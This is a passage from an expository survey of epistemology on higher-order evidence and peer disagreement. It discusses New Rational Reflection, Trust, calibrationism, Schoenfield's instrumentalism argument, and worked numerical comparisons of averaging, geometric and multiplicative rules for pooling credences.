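That mismatch is mild, but New Rational Reflection also permits extreme ones. Dorst's 2020 survey gives an example that carries over to the minute clock. When the hand is at 17, you should have credence 2/3 that it is at an even number, because you leave open 16, 17 and 18. But if it is at 16 or 18, the rational credence that it is at an even number is only 1/3. So you should have credence 2/3 that the hand is at an even number *and* that your evidence counts against this. The same happens at every position, so if you had to bet at even odds on whether the number was even or odd, looking at the clock would guarantee that you favoured the wrong answer, and you would do better not to look.

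Dorst concludes from this that New Rational Reflection is too weak and that the simple clock model is flawed. He proposes a stronger rule, Trust. In its simplest form, it requires that if you learn that the rational credence in a claim is at least *t*, your own credence become at least *t*. The clock model breaks this rule, because if you learned that the rational credence in "even" was at least 2/3, you would know that the hand was at an odd number. Trust still allows rational doubt about what is rational, and it allows the Selena case. Ben Levinstein proved, in effect, that Trust holds exactly when a person expects the rational credences to be at least as accurate as her own, however she values accuracy. Some philosophers think Trust is too strong, because it excludes models in which people in bad epistemic situations cannot tell how bad they are.

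Suppose that on Monday Aisha should be 50 percent confident that her total evidence supports G to degree 0.99, and 50 percent confident that it supports the denial of G to the same degree. Trust then requires her credence in each to be at least 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, so she has to be almost exactly undecided. A steadfaster who lets her keep 0.99 in G while she has these doubts must reject Trust. Titelbaum would say instead that she should not have the doubts. A calibrationist has a different reason to reject this description of her doubts. If her total evidence includes the news about oxygen, and calibrationism is true, that evidence supports a credence of 0.5 in G, and she could know that it does. Her doubts are about what the gauge readings support by themselves.

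In two other essays in the collection, Worsnip and Skipper disagree about whether a person's total evidence can mislead her about what it supports. Worsnip (2019), in *Can Your Total Evidence Mislead About Itself?*, uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that higher-order evidence tends to bear more strongly on claims about what the evidence supports than on the original question. If so, bad news about Aisha's reasoning could greatly reduce her confidence that the gauges support G but reduce her confidence in G much less. Worsnip thinks it plausible that total evidence sometimes misleads in this way. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Defeat and the Impossibility of Self-Misleading Evidence*, argues that it never does. On his account, higher-order evidence affects which conditional beliefs are rational, and this gives it enough force to keep Aisha's confidence in G in line with her confidence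 that the gauges support G.

### Evidence that is expected to mislead

Looking at the clock makes a person worse off on one artificial question. Horowitz (2019) argues in *Predictably Misleading Evidence* that higher-order evidence creates a similar problem much more widely. Ordinary evidence can mislead, but a person should not be able to predict that it will.

Suppose that on Sunday Aisha thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she will be impaired on Monday. Given E, simply staying at 0.99 would have an expected score of 0.990, as before. Now suppose that she will find out whether she is impaired, and that she will then calibrate. She will stay at 0.99 if she is well and drop to 0.5 if she is not. By her Sunday credences, the expected score is

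(0.9 × 0.990) + (0.1 × 0.75) = 0.966.

So on Sunday she should hope not to find out. A calibrationist might reply that the 10 percent risk should already have lowered her Monday credence to about 0.94. That reduces the loss but doesn't remove it, because the expected score of 0.94 would still be about 0.988 by her Sunday credences.

On Monday, by contrast, a pilot who has already calibrated to 0.94 thinks that G is only 50 percent likely if she is impaired. By her own credences, staying at 0.94 has an expected score of about 0.944, while finding out whether she is impaired has an expected score of 0.966, so finding out looks like an improvement. The calibrationist therefore needs some reason to prefer the Monday standpoint, and conditionalization does not provide one. Horowitz examines the radical idea that two separate norms apply in these cases. She then suggests that mainstream accounts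 may be able to handle the cases without this idea, but only if they deny that rationality requires believing what is likely given one's evidence.

### Treating a judgment as a reading

To calibrate, Aisha has to estimate how reliable her reasoning is, and using that same reasoning to make the estimate would be circular. Independence principles forbid her from doing so, which would block her argument that she must be one of the pilots whom the altitude does not affect. Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*, thinks that existing versions are vague or ambiguous, and that a precise one is surprisingly hard to state. For instance, the principle can't require Aisha to ignore all the evidence behind her conclusion, because her altimeter reading may enter into her fuel calculation but is also how she knows that she is at risk. She has to set aside her reasoning from the evidence to G while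 keeping the evidence.

The instrument model seems to offer a precise way to do this, since it starts from a credence that owes nothing to the instrument. In *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, Schoenfield asks what happens if Aisha applies the model to her judgment about what E supports. Call the claim that E supports G "Support". Before she sees the gauges she has credence 0.5 in G, and she knows that E strongly supports either G or its denial. The argument then goes as follows:

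1. Her reasoning produces the reading "E supports G". She conditionalizes on the fact that she made this judgment, and her credence in Support rises.
2. She learns that her reasoning does no better than chance. An instrument like that should leave her where she was before the reading, so her credence in Support returns to its prior value.
3. A bridge principle ties G to Support. Schoenfield uses a variant of New Rational Reflection, adjusted to concern what E alone supports. On this principle, if *x* is her credence in Support, her credence in G given E should be 0.99*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*).
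4. Calibrationists want her final credence in G to be 0.5. The sum equals 0.5 only when *x* is 0.5, so her prior credence in Support must have been 0.5 too.
5. But the same bridge principle applies before she makes any judgment. If her prior credence in Support is 0.5, her credence in G given E alone must also be 0.5.

So E alone does not support G, although the story began by stipulating that it does.

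An instrumentalist could drop the stipulation and say that the support for G comes from E together with the fact that Aisha judged that E supports G. Her credence in G would be 0.5 at the start, 0.5 given E, and high given E and the judgment, and it would return to 0.5 when she learned of the impairment. Every step would follow from conditionalization. Schoenfield thinks this fails because of the judgment's content. A pilot who had followed the argument would be confident that E supports neither G nor its denial. Her credence in Support should then be close to zero rather than 0.5, so she could not sincerely make the judgment that the instrumentalist counts as evidence for G.

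The argument also raises a problem for the more usual picture, on which an ideal Bayesian has worked out what every possible body of evidence supports before she has any experience. Schoenfield points out that such a person did not form her opinion about E while flying, so it is hard to see why a fault in her thinking on the plane should affect it. It is also unclear why her credence should fall to 0.5 in particular, if that was never her prior.

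### Ways out

A calibrationist could accept that Aisha should depart from conditionalization. Bayesians already make allowances for people who forget things or have not worked out all the logical consequences of their beliefs. But those allowances are usually for imperfect thinkers, and many calibrationists, including Christensen, insist that even an ideal thinker should respond to evidence that she has reasoned badly.

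Another possibility is to use two notions of rationality. Schoenfield's difficulty arises because "rational" describes both what the instrument measures and how Aisha should use its readings. If her judgment concerned what was "shmational", a different standard, she could consistently think that E makes G shmational while denying that E alone makes it rational. Several philosophers have proposed distinctions that could serve this purpose, such as Declan Smithies's contrast between ideal and non-ideal rationality and Schoenfield's own contrast between the best plan to follow and the best plan to make. Dorst worries that such distinctions may not remove doubt about what is rational, because making proper allowance for one's imperfections is also hard, and a person can therefore be unsure what she should think even by the non-ideal standard.

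Julia Staffel's *Unfinished Business* (2025) instead distinguishes the transitional attitudes someone has while still working towards an answer from the terminal attitudes she settles on. One could then say that the news about oxygen takes Aisha from a terminal attitude back to a transitional one, and that different standards apply to each.

Levinstein treats higher-order evidence as a loss of information. He compares it with a case from Frank Arntzenius in which a coin toss decides whether you travel to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, the guardians will replace your memories with memories of the mountains when you arrive. If you go through the mountains, you are certain of your route on the way. After you arrive, your credence that you came through the mountains should drop to 0.5, even though nobody has tampered with your memory, because you would have the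 same memories either way. Darren Bradley's *Bayesianism and Self-Doubt* (2021) also draws an analogy between self-doubt and memory loss.

Schoenfield doubts that Aisha becomes less confident in G because she has lost information. The lost information would have to be something she knew before the news about oxygen and no longer knows afterwards. She still knows what the gauges read. She was never certain that those readings support G, since even an ideal starting point can leave room for doubt about that. She might no longer know her earlier credences, but Schoenfield questions whether rational updating depends on knowing them. Levinstein could press the point about earlier credences, since in Christensen's version of the case the drug also casts doubt on the thinker's memories of them.

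Schoenfield suggests separating two senses in which a person can have a credence. If asked before the flight how likely G is given E, Aisha might have no answer within five seconds, so her *instantaneous* credence is 0.5. But she is disposed to reach a high credence if she thinks carefully, so her *reflective* credence is high. On the plane, she works through the gauge readings and finds out what she thinks on reflection. She treats this as an expert's opinion, so her instantaneous credence rises. When she learns about the oxygen, she stops treating her reflective opinion as expert, and her instantaneous credence returns to 0.5. These changes follow from conditionalization, and the account avoids the earlier contradiction because she is uncertain about her own reflective opinions, not about what is rational.

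Aisha's reflective credence does not follow conditionalization. On the ground, she was disposed to think that she would have enough fuel, even supposing she would be hypoxic. Once she is hypoxic, no amount of thought will convince her of this. Schoenfield explains the change with a deliberately silly notion, a "paper-credence", which is the opinion someone would have after reading every piece of paper within arm's reach. If a newspaper predicting rain is within reach, a person's paper-credence in rain is high. If somebody moves the newspaper out of reach, her paper-credence falls, though she has neither read anything nor lost any evidence. Similarly, the altitude prevents Aisha from reaching the conclusions she would draw if she could think clearly.

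Schoenfield offers this as a sketch of what people do when they give up a belief in such cases, not as a theory of ideal rationality. A steadfaster could accept this account as psychology and still say that Aisha's evidence supports 0.99. In reply, a calibrationist would have to explain why her instantaneous credence is the one that should guide her.

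## Averaging credences with a peer

Higher-order evidence can also come from another person. If someone as able as you reaches a different answer, one of you has probably made a mistake, and it could be you. In Christensen's standard example from 2007, five friends add a 20 percent tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. You do the sum in your head and become highly confident that each person owes $43, while a friend becomes highly confident that it is $45. Christensen thinks you should now have roughly equal credence in the two answers.

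An epistemic peer is someone as competent, impartial and able to assess the evidence on a question as you are. On the equal weight view, a peer's opinion should count as much as your own. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends this view with a series of horse races. Suppose you regard a friend as equally good at judging who won, but whenever you disagree you are 70 percent confident that you are right. After a hundred disagreements you would expect to have been right about seventy times, so you would conclude that you are the better judge. Elga finds it absurd that you could reach this conclusion without checking any of the results.

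On his own version of the view, you set aside your reasoning about the disputed question, much as Christensen's independence principle requires. You then estimate how likely you would be to be right, given what you have learned about the circumstances of the disagreement. Suppose that you and your friend each get such sums right 90 percent of the time, make mistakes independently, and never make the same one. There is a 9 percent chance that only you are right, a 9 percent chance that only your friend is, and a 1 percent chance that you are both wrong. Given that you disagree, each of you is right with probability 9/19, or about 0.47. Other circumstances can favour one side. If you get $28 and your friend gets $280, her answer will seem insane to you, and you would have expected beforehand to be right in such a disagreement.

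Elga warns that his equal weight view does not always mean averaging two people's credences. But conditionalizing on a disagreement requires prior opinions about how each person would perform in many kinds of circumstances, while averaging requires only two numbers. Many philosophers therefore identify equal weight with averaging. Kelly describes the view this way in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* before rejecting it. In his example, an atheist with credence 0.1 in God's existence and an agnostic with credence 0.5 should both move to 0.3. One of his objections is that the same evidence might make a range of credences reasonable. If two peers know that both of their credences fall within this range, he sees no reason for either to move. A defender of equal weight can reply that evidence always makes exactly one credence reasonable, but Kelly thinks that is an extremely strong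 claim.

### What an exact rule would need

Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, ask what exact rule the view could mean. They think that any acceptable rule must give both peers credences that obey the laws of probability, and must not create disagreements where there were none. The peers' final credences must also not depend on whether they conditionalize on a new fact before or after responding to their disagreement.

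They consider three more constraints but are less committed to them. One is that the peers should end up agreeing completely. Another is that their new credence in a claim should depend only on their old credences in that claim. The third is that if both peers think one claim is evidence for another, evidence against it or irrelevant to it, they should still think so afterwards. Carl Wagner had shown that a group that combines its opinions under the last two constraints must adopt one member's credences, which does not give the members equal weight.

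Averaging also depends on which claims the two people are peers about. In an example that Jehle and Fitelson credit to Christensen, two people are equally good at identifying flying mammals, and flying animals in general, but only one of them knows whether a platypus is a mammal. If they average only the credences on which they are peers, their credences may no longer add up to 1. Jehle and Fitelson therefore let them change their other credences too, but by as little as possible.

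### Averaging before and after learning something

Their main example involves two claims, p and q. Suppose p is that a restaurant will raise its prices and q is that it will be full on Saturday. Two peers, Ann and Ben, have these credences in the four possible combinations:

| | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both p and q | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Only p | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Only q | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
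| Neither | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.225 |

If they average first and then learn p, their credence in q becomes 0.325/(0.325 + 0.225), or 0.591. If they learn p first, Ann's credence in q becomes 0.1/0.3, or 0.333, and Ben's becomes 0.55/0.8, or 0.6875, which average to 0.510. So the result depends on whether they average before or after learning about the price rise.

Averaging also reverses Ann and Ben's shared opinion that a price rise would make a full restaurant less likely. Learning p would lower Ann's credence in q from 0.4 to 0.333, and Ben's from 0.7 to 0.6875. (The paper misprints 0.6875 as 0.5909 at one point.) But on the averaged credences, learning p *raises* the credence in q from 0.55 to 0.591. Ben is more confident than Ann in both claims, so averaging their credences makes the claims positively correlated.

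### Should the order matter?

Jehle and Fitelson note that if responding to a peer is a form of conditionalization, as Elga thinks, the order cannot matter. Conditionalizing on two facts gives the same result whichever comes first. But Ann may not learn the same two facts in each case. If she learns p and then asks Ben about q, he tells her 0.6875, and she may never find out that his credence in p had been 0.8. If she sees all of his credences first, she will know that he was much more confident than she was that the price would rise. When the price rises, she has some reason to trust him more than herself.

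Averaging first can represent this reasoning. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her credences are the ones to trust and a 50 percent chance that Ben's are. Her overall credences are then the averages in the table. Ben thought p much more likely than Ann did, so learning p raises her probability that his credences are the ones to trust from 50 to 73 percent (0.4/0.55), and her credence in q rises to 0.591. On this interpretation, the reversal makes sense because p is evidence against q whichever of them is right, but it is also evidence that Ben is the one to trust, and he is more confident in q.

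This defence does not justify averaging both before and after learning p. If Ann knows all of Ben's original credences in both cases, her total evidence is the same at the end, so her credence should be too. On this interpretation she should no longer give him equal weight once they have learned p, and 0.510 is the wrong answer. Kuan (2020), in *Beyond linear conciliation*, adds that sensitivity to order lets other people manipulate the result. Someone who wanted Ann and Ben to be confident in q could hide the news about prices until they had averaged.

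The order in which someone meets several peers can matter too. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, give the example of a person with credence 0.3 who meets peers with credences 0.5 and 0.8. Averaging with each in turn leaves her at 0.6 if she meets the more confident peer last and at 0.525 if she meets that peer first. Averaging all three credences at once gives 0.533. She could avoid the problem by keeping a running average of everyone's original credences, but she would have to track how many people had already influenced each of her opinions.

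### Coming close to the average

Christensen had suggested only that one should come close to splitting the difference. Jehle and Fitelson therefore consider rules that let each peer end up within some small distance of the average. These rules can be consistent with conditionalization if the permitted distance is large enough. Jehle and Fitelson report that the distance must be more than 0.0625 in Ann and Ben's case, and more than 0.1 in some other cases.

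Their figure for Ann and Ben seems too high for the rule as they state it. If both peers adopted credences of 0.31, 0.245, 0.25 and 0.195 in the four combinations, all of their credences would be within 0.05 of the average, including their credence in q after learning p. They would also still think that p was evidence against q, but only barely. Exact averaging is still impossible, so a defender of equal weight has to say how far from the average the peers' credences can acceptably be.

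She must also choose between full agreement and equal changes in credence. With the credences just suggested, Ann and Ben would agree completely, but Ann's credence in "only p" would have moved by 0.045 and Ben's by 0.005. If their credences had to move by equal amounts, they would sometimes still disagree slightly. Jehle and Fitelson show that no rule of this kind can always achieve both, and they leave the choice to defenders of the view.

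### Geometric averaging

Kuan argues that these are problems with ordinary averaging, also called linear pooling, and that people can compromise in other ways. One alternative is the geometric average. For each of the four combinations, Ann and Ben multiply their credences and take the square root, then scale the results so they add to 1. For "both p and q", the square root of 0.1 × 0.55 is 0.235. The four square roots add to 0.812, so the new credence is 0.235/0.812, or 0.289. The other three credences become 0.275, 0.261 and 0.174.

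If they then learn p, their credence in q becomes 0.512. They get the same result if they learn p before averaging, because learning p rules out two of the combinations without changing the ratio between the other two, and the geometric average depends only on these ratios. Geometric averaging also preserves their shared opinion that p is evidence against q, since learning p lowers their credence in q from 0.550 to 0.512.

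The disadvantage is that the result for a claim depends on how finely the peers divide up the possibilities. Using all four combinations, Ann and Ben get a credence of 0.564 in p. If they consider only whether p is true, they get 0.567. The difference is small here, but this dependence can also change a credence that two peers already share. Suppose one peer has credences of 0.2, 0.1, 0.35 and 0.35 in the four combinations and the other has 0.1, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.35. Both have credence 0.3 in p, but after geometric averaging their credence in p is 0.288. Both have become less confident in p, even though neither doubted the other's opinion about it.

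Ordinary averaging avoids this. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) notes that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only method that preserves unanimous opinions and lets people combine their credences in each claim separately. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis using Bayesian Inference* (2022) reports that no formula can both fit with conditionalization and give a claim the same credence however the possibilities are divided. Adopting one person's credences would do both, but that is not a compromise. Some statisticians reply that a group's combined opinion belongs to no single person, so it need not behave like one person's credences. That does not help Ann and Ben, who are each deciding what to believe.

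### Multiplying credences

Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying the credences without taking the square root. If two peers have credences x and y in a claim, both should move to

xy / (xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)).

Two people who each have credence 0.8 that Horse A won the race should therefore move to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. Either kind of averaging would leave them at 0.8, as if neither had learned anything from the other. In a similar example from Christensen, a doctor who has allowed for her own fallibility is 0.97 confident in a drug dose, and a colleague independently reaches 0.96 confidence in the same dose. Averaging would make her slightly less confident, although she has learned that someone else got the same answer. Multiplying raises her confidence to about 0.999.

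This rule still gives the two people equal weight, in the sense that swapping their credences would not change the result. The three methods compare as follows:

| | Averaging | Geometric | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in q: combine, then learn p | 0.591 | 0.512 | 0.524 |
| Credence in q: learn p, then combine | 0.510 | 0.512 | 0.524 |
| Credence in p, using all four combinations | 0.550 | 0.564 | 0.618 |
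| Credence in p, considered alone | 0.550 | 0.567 | 0.632 |
| Two peers at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 |

Kuan says that multiplying is incompatible with conditionalization. Easwaran and colleagues say the two are compatible, and in this example they are. The disagreement seems to depend on what the peers learn. If they become certain of p, the result is the same whether one or both of them had ruled out the other possibilities before multiplying. If their evidence for p is uncertain, multiplying afterwards counts that evidence twice.

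The result of multiplying also depends, sometimes dramatically, on how people divide up the possibilities. Easwaran and colleagues imagine that you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, while Alice has credence 0.5 in each of April 8 and April 9. If you apply the rule only to whether it is April 8, Alice's credence leaves yours at 1/365. Applying the rule to all 365 days gives the right answer, 0.5.

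### When multiplying is justified

The formula is the instrument formula with your peer's credence in place of the instrument's reliability. It follows from conditionalization if you think her chance of reporting credence y is proportional to y when the claim is true and to 1 − y when it is false. Her report must also be independent of whatever led to your credence, given whether the claim is true.

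The two doctors might meet this condition even if they have the same information about the patient, as long as one doctor's mistake does not make the other's more likely. Two forecasters who read the same weather data and both conclude that there is an 80 percent chance of rain do not meet it. Their agreement is a good reason to think they have read the data correctly, but not to become 94 percent confident of rain. How agreement should affect people's confidence therefore depends on whether they are unsure because they might have reasoned badly or because the evidence itself is inconclusive.

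The rule can also count the same opinion twice. Suppose you have credence 0.8 and two peers each have credence 0.6. Applying the rule to all three gives 0.9. But if the peers have already applied it to each other's credences, both are now at 0.69. Combining your credence with theirs then gives 0.95, because each peer's original opinion is counted twice. Easwaran and colleagues offer the rule as a shortcut for people who cannot do the full Bayesian calculation, and they suggest adjustments for peers who share background knowledge.

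The rule works especially well when people have separate evidence about an objective chance. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) discusses Franz Dietrich's result that, in such cases, multiplying credences effectively adds the other person's evidence to your own. Suppose you and a friend start with no opinion about how biased a coin is. You see three heads in four tosses, and she sees two heads in six. If you multiply your credence in each possible bias by hers, you get the same result as someone who saw five heads in ten tosses.

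### Can averaging be a form of conditionalization?

Averaging does badly when other people have evidence that you lack. Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, describes a theorem of Richard Bradley's about experts who start with the same credences as you and then learn more than you have. If you hear from only one of them, you should adopt her credence. If you hear from several, Bradley showed that taking a weighted average with fixed weights agrees with conditionalization only in the trivial case where the experts always report the same credence. Suppose one expert reports 0 because she has learned that the claim is false, and another reports 0.6. Your credence should be 0, but any average that gives weight to both will be higher. Romeijn says that later work refined and corrected the theorem. The theorem does not settle what peers with the same evidence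 should do, because neither has learned more than the other.

Romeijn gives the best defence of averaging, using a result by Christian Genest and Mark Schervish. With one peer and one claim, you can always find conditional credences for which conditionalizing on the peer's report gives the same answer as averaging. Suppose your credence is 0.5 and you think your peer is equally likely to report 0.8 or 0.2. Averaging would move your credence to 0.65 if she reports 0.8 and to 0.35 if she reports 0.2. Conditionalizing gives the same results if your credence that she will report 0.8 is 0.65 given that the claim is true and 0.35 given that it is false. Someone with these credences can reasonably use averaging as a shortcut.

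But these opinions are quite specific. Before hearing from your peer, you must expect her credence to equal yours on average. If your credence is 0.5, you must also think that when she is 80 percent confident, the claim is true only 65 percent of the time. If you hold that credence because you have no evidence, you are treating her as overconfident.

Romeijn's interpretation of the weights raises another difficulty. If your peer is always nearly certain one way or the other, the weight you give her equals the probability that she endorses the claim if it is true, minus the probability that she endorses it if it is false. If you give her a weight of 0.5 and your credence is 0.5, you must think these probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. If your credence is 0.8, you must think they are 0.9 and 0.4. So to keep her weight fixed, your view of her error rates has to depend on your opinion about the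 disputed claim, which is hard to reconcile with judging her reliability independently of the dispute.

Nissan-Rozen and Spectre, in *A Pragmatic Argument against Equal Weighting*, object to any fixed weight. They think that if you regard someone as at least as competent as you, and she is rational and wants what you want, you should accept a payment to let her decide whether you take a bet. Suppose again that your credence is 0.5 and your peer will report 0.8 or 0.2. A bet costs $30 and pays $100 if the claim is true, so you would take it. If her credence is 0.2, she will turn it down. But if you average, learning her credence would only lower yours to 0.35, and you would still expect the bet to make $5. There is a 50 percent chance of this, so you expect to lose $2.50 by letting her decide. Averaging therefore implies that you should refuse $1 to let her do so.

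Nissan-Rozen and Spectre conclude that the weight you give an opinion should depend on what that opinion is. A defender of averaging could reply that their test is too strict because it applies to each bet separately. Even if a cautious judge and a bold one are equally accurate overall, you could have good reason to prefer one of them for a particular bet.
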